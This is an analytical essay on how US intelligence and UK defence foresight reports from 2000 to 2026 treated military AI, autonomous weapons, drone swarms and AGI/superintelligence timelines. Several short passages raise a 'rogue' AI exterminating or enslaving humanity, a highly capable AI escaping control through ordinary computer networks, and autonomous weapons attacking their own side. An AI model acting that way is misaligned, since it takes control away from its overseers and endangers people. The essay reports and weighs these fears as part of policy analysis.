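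The National Intelligence Council listed AI decision-making, long-range weapons and disinformation among the dangers in a chart of what makes war between major powers more or less likely. It also expected robotics and automated systems to complicate deterrence. Many countries have no clear doctrine for such new capabilities, so their opponents cannot easily tell what would provoke a response. Leaders might also strike first in a crisis for fear of losing their advanced weapons in a surprise attack.

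The same chart gives reasons for restraint. Leaders fear the losses a major war would bring and doubt that they could control it, and they can often get what they want through cyber attacks or economic pressure. The council also said that nuclear weapons would continue to deter "absent major technological change", but it did not say here what kind of change would be large enough.

The council expected countries to struggle to agree on arms control for AI because they define AI differently, because the same technology has civilian and military uses, and because armed forces depend on commercial and often international companies to develop it. It listed norms on AI among those still in "early development", with future agreement uncertain. Pressure for rules might grow if a crisis showed how dangerous uncontrolled development could be.

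The National Intelligence Council suggested that AI-guided autonomous vehicles could allow a single terrorist to strike dozens of targets in one incident, although it expected that most terrorist attacks over the next 20 years would still involve small arms and home-made bombs. It also warned that propagandists could use AI to tailor messages to large audiences, predict their reactions and adjust the messages almost immediately.

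### The small part of AI in the five scenarios

Very little of this appears in the scenarios for 2040. The National Intelligence Council built them from three uncertainties: how severe the world's shared problems become, how states and other actors engage with one another, and what states choose to prioritise. The pace of technological progress is not one of them. The council names AI in only two of the five scenarios, and its role in both is economic.

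| Scenario | What happens | Part played by AI | Armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | The United States and its allies lead a democratic revival | Research on AI and other technologies helps to produce an economic boom; the allies lead in AI by the mid-2030s | Russia and China invest in asymmetric weapons and disinformation |
| A World Adrift | Rules break down and China gains influence | Not named | China forces Taiwan into talks on unification by 2035 |
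| Competitive Coexistence | The United States and China trade and compete | Not named | Low risk of major war; cyber attacks and espionage continue |
| Separate Silos | The world splits into self-sufficient blocs | Advances in AI help to make the blocs economically viable | Small wars at the edges; large armed forces avoid one another |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | A global famine leads to radical cooperation | Not named | Terrorism and cyber attacks by groups that resist the changes |

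None of the five scenarios in the 2021 edition includes a war between major powers, so a planner could not use them to see how AI would affect one or to test a force against an enemy with better AI. The 2017 edition is more useful for this, because military AI makes a nuclear crisis worse in its scenario about India and Pakistan. The 2021 edition describes rapid escalation more fully than that scenario does, but in its chapter on international affairs, not in the scenarios.

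### What people could have foreseen in 1919

The fullest American treatment is the National Intelligence Council's *The Future of the Battlefield* (2021). The council's Strategic Futures Group wrote it, with help from outside experts and intelligence analysts, to inform *Global Trends 2040*. The paper covers how countries will fight, not why. It divides the subject into hardware (weapons and technologies), software (the doctrine and training that determine their use, not computer programs), and users (the states and other groups that fight with them).

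To show why hardware is only part of the problem, the council imagined someone in 1919 trying to predict the next great war. Aircraft, aircraft carriers, tanks and submarines all existed by the end of the First World War, so it would not have been hard to predict that countries would use them again. It would have been difficult to predict how each country would use them, given its own experience and traditions, and which weapons would prevail over others. The council believed the same was true in 2021.

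In France in 1940, for example, the French army had at least as many tanks as the German army, and some had thicker armour and better guns. But the French spread many of theirs among the infantry, while the Germans concentrated theirs in armoured divisions with radios and close air support. A forecaster in 1919 who predicted that armies would have many tanks would have been right about both, but couldn't have used that prediction to tell which would win.

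For AI, this argument means that a list of future systems is less useful than it seems. Two countries could own the same target-recognition software in 2040, but one might use it to help analysts sort photographs and the other to direct a thousand drones without waiting for orders.

However, this argument works only for weapons that already exist when the forecaster is writing. Radar and the atomic bomb were both very important by 1945, but nobody in 1919 could have predicted them from the equipment of the First World War. Physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. The comparison suits AI only if the military AI of 2040 is an improved version of what armies had in 2021, as the bombers of 1940 were improved versions of earlier ones, rather than something that nobody had yet built. The National Intelligence Council leaned towards expecting improved versions. It described autonomous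 systems as "not new kinds of weapons" but as technologies that let existing vehicles and aircraft operate with less human involvement, for longer and in more dangerous places.

### Connectivity and lethality

The council sorted the new hardware into four areas: connectivity, lethality, autonomy and sustainability. AI has a direct role in connectivity and autonomy, and a smaller one in the other two.

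Connectivity covers how forces find the enemy, communicate and direct operations. The National Intelligence Council expected future war to depend less on firepower than on information, with the advantage going to the side that collects, analyses and sends it to its forces fastest. It suggested that by 2040 the balance between hiders and "seekers" may shift in favour of the seekers, because continuous surveillance of the whole world will become possible.

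The council gives submarines as an example. A single underwater sensor may pick up a faint sound that could be a submarine, a whale or a distant ship. With many cheap sensors and enough processing power, a navy can compare hundreds of faint signals and look for a pattern that no single sensor would reveal. Several nuclear powers rely on submarines to survive a first strike and retaliate. Although the council did not draw the connection in the paper, a reliable way to find them might therefore be the sort of "major technological change" that would weaken nuclear deterrence.

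It also expected the seekers to meet resistance. The more one side depends on its networks, the more the other will try to jam, deceive or destroy them, for instance with false satellite-navigation signals that lead vehicles to the wrong place.

On lethality, the council focused mostly on missiles. It expected weapons to combine high speed, long range, destructive power and accuracy, putting airfields and headquarters once safely behind the front within reach. Lasers and high-power microwaves might help defenders at almost no cost per shot, if engineers can supply enough power. AI already helped precision warheads recognise their targets.

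### Autonomous weapons and what could go wrong with them

In its discussion of autonomy, the National Intelligence Council began with uses few people would object to. Uncrewed vehicles on land and at sea could carry supplies, clear mines, scout enemy bunkers or search for submarines. The US Army was planning to field a robotic "mule", about the size of a small car, to carry equipment for infantry.

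The council also reasoned that as lethal autonomous weapons technology progresses, some countries may not care about keeping a human in the loop. By 2040, "truly autonomous" weapons could therefore move around the battlefield and choose their own targets, despite legal and ethical objections. The argument assumes technical progress, but the deciding factor is whether governments choose to give up human control. The council did not estimate how many countries would do this or suggest what might dissuade them.

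Swarms were the next development. Drones had already attacked in groups in autumn 2016, when at least a dozen dropped grenades and home-made bombs on forces fighting to retake Mosul from Islamic State. The council distinguished such attacks from a true swarm, in which the machines communicate and change their tactics and targets as the situation changes. Twelve drones that coordinate, unlike twelve flown separately by their own pilots, can send two to draw fire while the other ten attack from behind.

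AI could also affect command. The National Intelligence Council wrote that it can support human decision-makers or act as "a decisionmaking engine itself", and that by 2040 military decisions derived from AI would probably draw on satellite data in real time. It noted that China was pursuing AI for data analysis, war games, training and command decisions. The council gave these uses much less space than drones, but they are the most far-reaching in the paper, because software that helps a headquarters plan a campaign affects every weapon under its command.

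However, the council also saw one large weakness. Machine learning does well at "well-bounded tasks" but makes mistakes when the input is confusing or unexpected. A system trained on pictures of tanks in open country may not recognize a burning tank under a tarpaulin in a ruined street. The council imagined autonomous weapons so overwhelmed by the chaos of combat that they shut down, wander off or attack their own side. An enemy could also cause such confusion on purpose, which is what the council meant when its technology chapter predicted techniques to defeat AI. The council said AI must overcome this weakness to reach its full potential, but did not estimate when or whether it would.

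Sustainability, the last of the four areas, is about supply. Uncrewed trucks could make dull but dangerous journeys to the front, and 3D printers could make spare parts where soldiers need them. Supply runs are among the easier military tasks to automate because a truck can usually stop if its software can't handle a situation.

### Who would use the new weapons well

The National Intelligence Council described four ways of fighting that the new hardware might support, and thought armed forces could combine them. In a "fast offense", hypersonic and other missiles hit military and civilian targets almost at once, before the defender can respond. In a "zone defense", a small state watches and protects its territory with large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, which can be smaller and carry less fuel because they stay close to home. "Distributed warfare" spreads forces out so that no single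 missile can destroy much, but units that lose communications may be unable to fight together. The fourth mixes hired fighters, cyber attacks and disinformation, short of open war.

The council thought that weaker or rising powers may adapt more inventively than rich countries, because they have less to lose and fewer old systems to maintain, and can sometimes skip a generation of equipment. Its example is Iran, which in 2019 struck Saudi oil facilities with armed drones and cruise missiles, briefly shutting down more than 5% of world oil production. Private military companies might also adapt faster than state armies, because they are free of military bureaucracy and tradition. The council imagined a company that rents out robotic weapons and the mercenaries to operate them.

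This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Global Trends 2040* that early investors in AI gain disproportionate advantages. Both could be true if wealthy countries lead in the most advanced systems while poorer ones make better use of cheap drones. But the claim about early investors gives a defence minister a reason to spend heavily on AI at once, whereas the other argument is a reason to keep the force flexible and experiment with cheap equipment.

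The National Intelligence Council also did not expect better technology to produce quick victories. Wars between major powers could be extremely violent from the first minutes and still drag on without a result. *Global Trends 2040* noted that the most advanced weapons might matter less over time in a long war, because armies would use up or lose expensive systems faster than factories could replace them.

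### Capability claims and adoption claims

The main statements about AI and autonomy in Global Trends include unequal numbers of capability and adoption claims. Others concern the effects of AI once armies have adopted it.

| Published | Statement | Date given | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Political backing and money often decide which technologies reach the field | 2015 | Adoption |
| 2012 | Armed forces use more robots to protect soldiers and save manpower | 2030 | Adoption |
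| 2017 | The spread of autonomous weapons may make wars easier to start | 2035 | Effect of adoption |
| 2021 | AGI may match or exceed human understanding | None | Capability |
| 2021 | Cheap sensors and data analysis could transform the detection of targets | 2040 | Capability |
| 2021 | AI must overcome its mistakes on confusing input | None | Capability |
| 2021 | Weapons could choose and attack targets on their own | 2040 | Adoption, given enough capability |
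| 2021 | Military decisions derived from AI are likely to use satellite data in real time | 2040 | Both |
| 2021 | Countries that build AI into their armed forces gain strong advantages | None | Effect of adoption |

Most of the dates in the table are the years to which each edition looked ahead. In a report about 2040, "by 2040" leaves open whether the council expected something to happen in 2025 or 2039. The statement about autonomous weapons would be true whether they appeared one year after publication or 18 years after, and a planner would need to know which was more likely.

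The rarest claims are about what AI itself would be able to do. In its two 2021 publications, the National Intelligence Council did not estimate how well AI would plan, recognise targets or cope with surprises by 2030 or any other year. It described the weaknesses of existing AI but did not say how long they would last, although several of its other judgements depend on this. If AI continued to fail in confusing conditions, cautious armies would have good reason to keep people in charge of firing decisions, and autonomous weapons might remain rare. If the problem went away in five years, the same armies would face strong pressure to hand over those decisions before their rivals did.

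## What did British defence foresight say about AI before 2022?

Before 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence expected armed automated systems and drone swarms to spread by 2035, and thought it plausible that AI would change "the very nature of war" by 2050. It reached the second view only in 2018, in Global Strategic Trends 6 (GST 6). A 2015 ministry report on future warfare described many of the same machines but did not use the term "artificial intelligence".

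### Uncrewed weapons and robots, 2003 to 2014

The UK Ministry of Defence says that a 2001 ministry paper and later white papers prompted the first edition of Global Strategic Trends (GST) in 2003. By its 2007 edition, GST was warning that uncrewed weapons would make it possible to use lethal force without human intervention, which would raise legal and ethical problems.

The 2010 edition, GST 4, had a companion called *Future Character of Conflict*, which the UK Ministry of Defence (2015) later archived. The companion describes conflict as a "chaotic, human activity" in which the enemy also influences what happens. Yet planners have to commit large sums years ahead on the strength of long-range forecasts. They traditionally spread the risk by keeping balanced forces, with some of everything, but tighter budgets and a wider range of possible conflicts were making that harder to afford. A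 ministry in this position has to decide whether to invest in a technology such as military AI before it has much evidence that the technology works.

GST 5, the 2014 edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, has 13 themes. The ministry considered technology so important that it discussed the subject throughout the report instead of in a separate section. One of the themes is automation, which the announcement carried by WiredGov, *MOD identifies future strategic trends* (2014), lists alongside health, education and transport. GST 5 says that more capable robots are likely to change warfare, and that some countries might replace large numbers of soldiers with them by 2045, the last year it covers.

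### Automated weapons in Future Operating Environment 2035

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environment 2035* (2015), or FOE 35, built on GST 5 and examined what British forces would face in 20 years. It did not consider events after November 2014. The team said it was hard to pinpoint when a trend would emerge, so FOE 35 described developments on the way to 2035 as well as in that year. Its dates are therefore as imprecise as those in *Global Trends 2040*.

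The report calls weapons "automated" and never "autonomous". British military doctrine at the time reserved "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's broader intent, which no weapon could do. The report also distinguishes automated systems from remote ones. A drone that a pilot in Lincolnshire flies by hand over Iraq is remote but not automated, while a gun on a ship's deck may fire by itself a few metres from the crew.

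The ministry wrote that remote and automated systems, including armed ones, "will proliferate" over the next 20 years, and that developing countries and non-state groups would have growing access to them. It thought technological advances would "almost certainly" make swarm attacks possible. It also wrote that doubts about the machines might at first limit their use where commanders were unwilling to take risks, but that their use was likely to become commonplace as they improved and people came to trust them.

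The UK Ministry of Defence expected combat systems to develop along two paths. Some would be expensive, versatile machines meant to match, and perhaps replace, crewed aircraft or ships. Others would be cheap and able to do only one or two jobs. The ministry warned that the expensive systems might be harder to develop than crewed equipment and cost more to buy and run. The cheap ones could take up new technology quickly, and large numbers of them might give a small force the mass it lacked. For example, if an enemy sent 100 cheap drones against a warship carrying 48 air-defence missiles, the ship's guns and jammers would still have to stop 52 drones even if every missile hit.

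The ministry predicted that Western armed forces were "likely to insist" that people go on deciding which targets automated systems engage, while some adversaries might not accept the same legal and ethical limits. It also judged that legal and ethical concerns would probably restrict automated systems more than technical limits would. This prediction about adoption depends on a large assumption about capability, namely that the machines will work well enough for law and ethics to be the main obstacle. The ministry offered little evidence for that assumption. The US National Intelligence Council was more doubtful in 2021, when it gave considerable weight to the mistakes that machine learning makes on confusing input.

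FOE 35 covers much of what people would now call military AI under "Big Data analytics", the rapid analysis of very large amounts of information. The ministry expected that by 2035 software for processing language and spotting anomalies would be far more common and would identify activities and trends much earlier than conventional methods. It also expected models of social behaviour to help guide decisions, including the choice of targets, and cheap sensors to provide surveillance everywhere in real time.

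FOE 35 ends with a description of a commander's work in 2035. Powerful computers could improve forecasts and "perhaps provide courses of action", and the enemy might have the same help. The commander would have less time to respond to events, which would increase the risk of a miscalculated response. FOE 35 does not suggest that a computer might take the decision itself. It also warns that relying too much on technical solutions could weaken people's ability to learn and adapt.

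It warned that ministry purchasing programmes that take 10 to 20 years to develop equipment for a life of 30 to 50 years "may no longer be viable", because threats would change too fast. The long life of equipment was one of the ministry's main reasons for studying the distant future. If equipment had to change every few years, a good estimate of how fast the technology would move would be more useful than a broad picture of 2035.

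### The American counterpart

The US Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, published *Joint Operating Environment 2035* in July 2016 for much the same purpose. It also expected robots to work in groups and swarms by 2035, but it was more direct about machine judgement and foresaw robotic systems making autonomous decisions and delivering lethal force. The two teams differed more in how readily they described machines as making decisions than in what they expected machines to be able to do.

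The American paper is organised around six contexts for future conflict, such as ideological violence, rivalry between powers and a contest for cyberspace, and none of them is about AI. In the mid-2010s, military planners in both countries treated machine intelligence as a way to improve the tools used in familiar kinds of conflict.

### AI becomes a subject of its own in GST 6

Work on GST 6 began in early 2016. The team searched for the future-related topics with the most publications since 2014, surveyed people on five continents and chose 42 topics to research. It commissioned more than 70 papers from 42 institutions. The UK Ministry of Defence drew 16 "focus areas" from this work, subjects with great potential to change human life.

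Two of the 16 are directly about AI or automation. "Harnessing artificial intelligence" describes machines that can perceive, reason, solve problems, learn and plan, and suggests that they could challenge ideas about work and "maybe even human purpose". The ministry said culture, policy and commercial developments would affect how fast people adopted AI, but it didn't estimate how fast AI would improve. It advised governments to build public trust in AI and agree a technical, legal and ethical framework with allies. It added that failing to understand what AI can do might give competitors an advantage.

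"Greater automation and an increasingly diverse workforce" is mainly about jobs, but it includes the most important sentence on weapons in the summary, which refers to lethal force: "Policy, not technology, will decide if a human is needed inside the decision loop". The ministry had predicted in 2015 which way Western policy would go, but it left the question open in 2018.

AI also comes up in a third focus area, on weapons of mass effect, where the ministry said arms control would have to adapt to the use of AI in conflict. It expected negotiators to struggle because nobody had a clear concept of how armed forces would use such systems, and because countries would be unwilling to give up an advantage in a new technology.

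The ministry was far more willing to quantify progress in computing than in AI. It noted that a supercomputer built in 2017 could do 750,000 times as many calculations per second as one from 1993. It wrote that if this trend continued, computers in 2050 could be "hundreds of thousands of times" more powerful than those of 2018, although physical limits on microchips might slow progress.

The ministry's arithmetic is wrong and understates the growth its own trend implies. A 750,000-fold increase in 24 years means that performance doubled about every 15 months. Over the 33 years from 2017 to 2050, the same trend gives an increase of 750,000^(33/24), or about 120 million times. The ministry's figure is lower by a factor of several hundred. Computing power is only one ingredient of AI, and it was sensible to expect a slowdown. But the ministry mentioned the slowdown as a separate reservation,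 so it does not explain the gap.

### Faster decisions and the human role

In the chapter on conflict, the UK Ministry of Defence described machines taking over fighting in stages, but gave no dates for them. At first, machines would fight under close human supervision. As confidence grew, commanders could deploy them with less supervision. Eventually, countries that could afford machines would send them in before risking people. The ministry considered armed machines "likely" and said some "might" engage targets without human intervention.

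The ministry thought cyberspace was the ideal environment for AI, which could adapt defences to changing threats and constantly probe an opponent for weaknesses. Elsewhere, it expected AI to combine data from many sensors to keep leaders better informed. In theory, AI could make the oceans "virtually transparent", an idea the US National Intelligence Council also took up in 2021. The ministry then went further than FOE 35 and wrote that AI "will probably" come to make decisions automatically.

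The Ministry of Defence thought it plausible that some countries would hand defence against hypersonic missiles to an AI, mainly because of the missiles' speed. Warships already relied on automatic defences against missiles, and hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, would create the same need at many other targets. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers 1,000 kilometres in roughly ten minutes. In that time, defenders have to detect it, judge whether it is real, work out where it is going, reach a person with authority to respond and carry out the order. The ministry thought other countries might go further and let AI command wider operations by automated ships, aircraft and land vehicles, in the belief that this would give them an "overwhelming advantage".

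The ministry did not sufficiently justify moving from automated missile defence to automated command. Missile defence is a narrow task with a clear measure of success, and the operator usually has no better option than to let the machine fire. A campaign lasts for weeks or months, its aims are political and can change, and a commander often has hours to think. An army could reasonably automate missile defence and keep people in charge of campaigns. The stronger argument for automated command is that AI might plan better than a human staff, or that an enemy using AI could act several times before a human staff finished one plan. Both possibilities depend on how capable AI becomes, which the ministry did not try to estimate.

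The ministry presented ethical arguments for and against using AI in war. A machine feels no fear, fatigue or anger, so it might follow the laws of war more consistently than a frightened soldier. But it might also follow badly designed rules exactly and kill people without justification. An AI without ego or national pride might weigh the consequences of a war more soberly than a politician, or it might resort to violence too readily because it takes no account of suffering.

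These arguments depend on an outdated view of AI as an unemotional machine that follows rules. By 2018 the most successful systems learned from examples rather than following rules that people had written. The chapter on conflict mentions that capable adversaries would try to deceive sensors, but it barely covers how software that learns from examples fails on confusing input.

The ministry also considered who would build military AI. The best developers could earn salaries in the millions, and some would refuse to work on weapons. The ministry expected the Chinese and Russian governments to insist that technology firms help them anyway, which could give both countries a significant military advantage. It also thought one company might supply essential systems to both sides in a war.

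### Could AI change the nature of war?

In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that by 2050, "or perhaps before", AI and automation might plausibly have altered both the character and the nature of war. British military writers usually separate the two. The character of war is how people fight, which changes with weapons and tactics. Its nature is what these writers believe stays the same in every war, such as violence, chance, passion and political purpose. The ministry reasoned that machines could remove passion from war, and that violence might matter less if the decisive battles took place in cyberspace.

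This is a bold claim for a defence ministry, and the rest of GST 6 does not fully support it. In its summary, GST 6 describes war as "inherently a human activity" and says the ministry expects people to remain central to decisions. In the chapter on conflict, it asks where soldiers will find their values in a future where machines do most of the fighting and take the key decisions. In the same chapter, it says new laws will be needed "if" AI becomes advanced enough to be used in warfare, which treats that use as still uncertain. Planners could therefore cite GST 6 in support of very different views of how far military AI would go.

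GST 6 does give a date for much more capable AI, in its pages about work. It describes three stages. "Assisted intelligence", such as an autopilot, helps people with tasks. "Augmented intelligence", expected in the coming decades, makes decisions together with them. With "autonomous intelligence", machines think and act by themselves, and the report says "many researchers" believed it would arrive by 2050. This last stage is close to AGI, although the report does not compare it with human ability.

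Its cited source for that date is James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a popular book about the danger that machines more intelligent than people could end the human era. The ministry applied the date to employment, concluding that autonomous intelligence would further reduce the work that people are best placed to do. If the researchers were right, autonomous intelligence would also arrive while warships designed in 2018 were still at sea, but the chapter on conflict does not return to the prediction.

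That chapter mentions the fear that a "rogue" AI might exterminate or enslave humanity if people gave machines permission to kill. The ministry attributed this fear to "some" and did not say how seriously it took the idea. It then discussed the difficulty of banning autonomous weapons, but such a ban would do little about a highly capable AI that escaped control through ordinary computer networks.

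### The part of AI in the four future worlds

GST 6 includes four short scenarios, or "future worlds", which the UK Ministry of Defence used to test the findings of each chapter. It built them from two variables, state power and cooperation, and later used the same variables for GST 7.

| World | Who holds power | Technology | Armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateralism | States that cooperate through strong institutions | Commercial interests produce rapid innovation, with little incentive to turn it into weapons | Deaths continue to fall |
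| Multipolarity | Rival blocs, each led by a major power | Military needs come first and ethical limits weaken, but overall progress slows | Few deaths, but a high risk of major war |
| Network of actors | States, companies and large cities that cooperate | Companies drive rapid progress and law struggles to keep up | Mostly peaceful |
| Fragmentation | States, companies, cities and criminal groups that compete | All sides use new weapons without ethical limits, and defence spending is very high but spread across many actors | High risk of violence |

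The ministry does not name AI in any of these worlds when it applies them to conflict and security, but it does discuss AI on the facing page. There it lists, as a sign to watch for, how far law and ethics restrain the military use of AI. It also repeats that arms control must adapt to AI, and judges that AI and robotics "could be as transformational to warfare as radio and aviation".

In all four worlds, politics determines how fast technology advances. The ministry's case for slow progress among rival blocs is reasonable, since researchers and components would no longer cross borders freely. But rivalry can also speed up a technology that each bloc can develop alone and fears being without. None of the four worlds, and none of the five pathways in GST 7, shows what would happen if AI itself advanced very quickly.

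### The British view on the eve of 2022

By the end of 2021 the UK Ministry of Defence regarded several military uses of AI as close or already present, including automatic missile defence, uncrewed vehicles for supply and reconnaissance, swarms of cheap drones, automated cyber defence, and software that finds patterns in large amounts of surveillance data. Its *Integrated Operating Concept*, first published in 2020, listed machine learning and AI among technologies that would be proven by the following decade and then make a new generation of weapons possible.

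The Ministry of Defence also described much more distant possibilities for around 2050, including machines that do most of the fighting, AI that commands a campaign and software that thinks for itself. GST 6 raises the prospect of sentient machines but finds it more plausible that people will merely believe their machines are sentient.

The ministry said little about AI that fell between these two groups. Such AI could do a wide range of office and technical work, such as drafting orders, writing software or answering an analyst's questions, without fully thinking for itself. Few people were predicting such systems for the near future when GST 6 came out in October 2018. But a headquarters could use them without buying new weapons, so the ministry's slow equipment timetable was a poor guide to when they might matter.

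The ministry also left self-improving AI out of both its focus areas and its chapter on conflict. It considered AI taking over the work of drivers, factory workers and soldiers, but not what would happen if AI took over AI research. Progress might then keep accelerating, and the most far-reaching changes could come much sooner than the 30 years the ministry allowed for them.

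## What changed in British reports after 2022?

British reports offer the clearest comparison of official views on military AI before and after ChatGPT, because the British series continued and the American one did not. The change was slow to appear. GST 7, published by the UK Ministry of Defence in September 2024, mentioned chatbots but said less about AI in combat than the ministry had in 2018. FOEs 2040, published in March 2026, described artificial superintelligence (ASI) as feasible by 2040 but classed its arrival as unlikely. The ministry's account of how armed forces adopt new technology hardly changed.

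### The place of AI in GST 7

GST 7 has 456 pages, by the UK Defence Journal's count, and its section on AI fills fewer than four. Other chapters mention AI briefly, usually as one of several technologies. The UK Ministry of Defence identified 22 trends, one of which combines automation with dependence on AI. Its description of the technology driver puts AI last in a list that begins with sensors, data and storage.

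The ministry also set out the "big questions" about the next 30 years. The two technical ones were whether Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years) would still be relevant, and how far the physical and virtual worlds would merge. The ministry did not ask how capable AI would become. Chips matter a great deal to AI, but AI could advance quickly even if chips did not, because developers were also spending far more on each new model and improving their methods.

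AI is more prominent in the pages on rivalry between states, where the ministry put it first among the technologies in which countries compete for leadership, ahead of robotics, quantum computing and bioengineering. The ministry judged China's prospects by research spending, graduate numbers and patent applications. It also expected companies to stay ahead of most governments in developing such technologies, and perhaps to set the rules for using them.

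### Chatbots, images and self-coding AI

GST 7 named two chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard, although Google had renamed Bard in February 2024, seven months before the report came out. The ministry expected such programs to find information, write reports, carry out business transactions and give people access to material in other languages. It wrote that by 2055 they "may be helping to break down language barriers", but people were already translating with ChatGPT in 2023.

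The most precise statement about capability is that AI is likely to surpass people on image-based tasks by 2030. It includes a date and an indication of likelihood, which is rare in either series, but the ministry did not specify which tasks it meant. Finding a tumour on a scan and working out from a picture why a bridge collapsed are both image-based tasks, and a machine might master the first many years before the second. The footnote is little help because it cites a July 2023 news item about GPT-3, a text-only language model, matching undergraduates at reasoning.

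GST 7 also described generative AI able to write its own code or develop itself as "not an implausible development" in the longer term. Self-improving AI might make many of the report's other projections far too slow. But the consequences the report described were mostly civilian and fairly minor, such as personalised computer games, holidays in virtual space and jobs in virtual worlds. It did not connect self-coding AI with weapons, cyber attacks or the pace of research.

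It is also unclear how distant the ministry thought this was. At the start of the same section, it gave "self-developing" AI with reasoning skills as an example of AI advancing faster than regulation, which makes this sound already under way.

The term AGI does not appear in the section on AI, the chapter on conflict or the glossary, except in the web address of a magazine article in a footnote. The term was not obscure by then, since the US National Intelligence Council had defined it three years earlier in *Structural Forces*, a part of *Global Trends 2040*.

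### How old the evidence was

The sources help explain these gaps. The section on AI cites 23 sources, not counting those in a paragraph on digital twins (virtual copies of physical objects).

| Year of source | Number cited |
|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 3 |
| 2020 | 7 |
| 2021 | 7 |
| 2022 | 2 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 0 |

Nineteen of the 23 sources are older than ChatGPT, and more than half were at least three years old when GST 7 came out. The other four date from 2023, the latest from October. They are the news item about GPT-3, a United Nations web page on AI in education, a BBC article on bringing dead film stars back to the screen, and a university's announcement about AI in elections. None of the four is a technical study of what the leading models could do.

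The team did update other subjects, and GST 7 cites articles from March 2024 on China's defence budget and on genetically modified crops. A source from 2020 is often good enough for a subject like population, where the figures change slowly and predictably. But a 2020 source on AI predates the systems that had made AI a priority for governments by 2024.

GST 7 does not record everything British officials knew. In March 2024 the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office commissioned a short RAND Europe study of the strategic risks and opportunities of military AI. The ministry's foresight team was still finishing GST 7 at the time, and the report covers the subject thinly.

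### Autonomous weapons and the battlefield in GST 7

The chapter on conflict devotes one paragraph to automation and autonomy. The ministry reasoned that populations in much of the developed world would grow more slowly or shrink, so some governments might need automated forces because they would not have enough troops, while others would want them for the advantage they bring. It then used American and Chinese research budgets for 2023 to identify the technologies most likely to spread, including cheap and expensive drones, high-energy weapons, wide-area surveillance, teams of people and machines, and AI that helps commanders make decisions.

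Research budgets are a reasonable guide to what armies will own in the early 2030s, because that equipment will come from current projects, but they are a poor guide to 2055, because nobody can fund work on ideas that don't exist yet. The ministry's prediction that these technologies would become "an increasing feature" of military operations by 2055 is also very weak, since it would be true even if armed forces then used only slightly more of them than in 2024.

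The ministry was more interested in what would make governments adopt autonomous systems or hold back. It listed:

- the cost of machines compared with that of employing people
- how many casualties the public will accept
- legal, ethical and policy objections
- how well the machines perform in combat.

The report predicted that governments would reach different answers and that these differences could upset the balance of military power. Some governments might keep large conventional forces alongside their machines as a hedge.

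Because new equipment takes so long to develop and buy, the UK Ministry of Defence thought any transition would probably be gradual, "except when major combat operations force more rapid change". Ukraine, for example, built a huge drone industry within about two years of the Russian invasion. The forecast of gradual change therefore applies to countries at peace. But GST 7 also says that people now considered a full-scale conflict with worldwide effects plausible. By the ministry's own reasoning, such a war would lead to much faster adoption.

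The ministry said more about AI in its discussion of information. By making data easier to gather and analyse, AI could give armed groups some of the intelligence capabilities that only states have now. It could also add to the confusion of war through convincing fake videos and biased algorithms. Elsewhere in the chapter, the ministry warned that a future cyber attack could do damage of "existential proportions", particularly if AI widened what attackers could do, but it did not explain how.

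GST 7 is more restrained about AI in warfare than GST 6. The 2024 chapter omits the ministry's 2018 descriptions of machines taking over the fighting in stages, AI commanding operations and a possible change in the nature of war. Its section on military capability opens with the size of armies, stocks of weapons and the ability of factories to replace losses, which the ministry said had become important again because of events since 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine seems to have influenced the chapter far more than the release of ChatGPT did.

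GST 7 has a short passage on AI safety in its closing pages. The ministry warned that unrestricted competition to develop AI could create risks with "far-reaching global consequences", but did not specify the risks. It also suggested that rival powers might build trust by working together on safe development.

### Superintelligence enters the vocabulary

FOEs 2040 replaced FOE 35, a 2015 report that the UK Ministry of Defence has now withdrawn. The new report makes bolder claims and looks 14 years ahead instead of 20. It puts AI first in a list of nine "novel and disruptive capabilities".

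In the first sentence of its one-paragraph entry on AI, the UK Ministry of Defence called an evolution from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) "feasible by 2040". Global Strategic Trends 7 (GST 7), published 18 months earlier, looked ahead to 2055 and mentioned self-coding software for computer games, but it didn't mention AGI or ASI in its discussion of AI or conflict.

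By 2026 this vocabulary was common among people who advise governments. In December 2025 RAND Europe (2025) and the Centre for Future Generations wrote that AGI had moved from speculation to the centre of political and strategic debate. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. One of their three main questions was how soon it might emerge. The ministry adopted the vocabulary without defining it or discussing when AGI might emerge.

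FOEs 2040 also gives no source for its date, "feasible by 2040". On its web page, the UK Ministry of Defence describes FOEs 2040 as "evidence-led", but the report has only four footnotes, which all explain terms such as the Group of Seven. A reader cannot tell whether the date came from a survey of researchers, a workshop or one official's reading.

### Feasible but improbable

At the end of FOEs 2040, the ministry listed ASI among its "high impact, low probability" possibilities. This does not contradict the earlier statement, since something can be feasible and still unlikely. But each statement read alone will leave a different impression, and neither includes a numerical probability. The British probability yardstick puts "unlikely" at about 25–35% and a "remote chance" at no more than about 5%. A defence ministry would have good reason to spend much more on preparing for an "unlikely"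 event than for one with a "remote chance".

The UK Ministry of Defence's bet is harder still to interpret because it covers more than the arrival of ASI. The bet is that ASI "replaces artificial general intelligence and is differentially adopted", meaning that some adopt it and others do not, or adopt it less. Suppose that there is a 40% chance of ASI by 2040, a 60% chance that it would then replace AGI, and an 80% chance that adoption would then be uneven. The chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 19%. The ministry could reasonably call that combination improbable while giving ASI alone a 40% chance.

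The wording also implies that AGI will arrive before ASI, and perhaps enter service, since something must exist before it can be replaced. Yet AGI is not in any of the ministry's three lists of bets, so planners can't tell how likely the ministry considered it, which is what they most need to know. Suppose the ministry thought there was a 10% chance of ASI by 2040. It might believe that AGI was 90% likely by then, with only an 11% chance that ASI would follow in time, or that AGI was only 12.5% likely, with an 80% chance that ASI would follow. In the first case, armed forces should expect AGI and prepare for it. In the second, AGI probably won't arrive, but if it does they may have very little time before ASI.

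Progress may not follow this ladder. Software might plan an air campaign better than any human staff but be hopeless at repairing a lorry. It would not be AGI by most definitions, but the side without it could still lose the war. A planner who waits for AGI as a warning of more dangerous systems could overlook such software.

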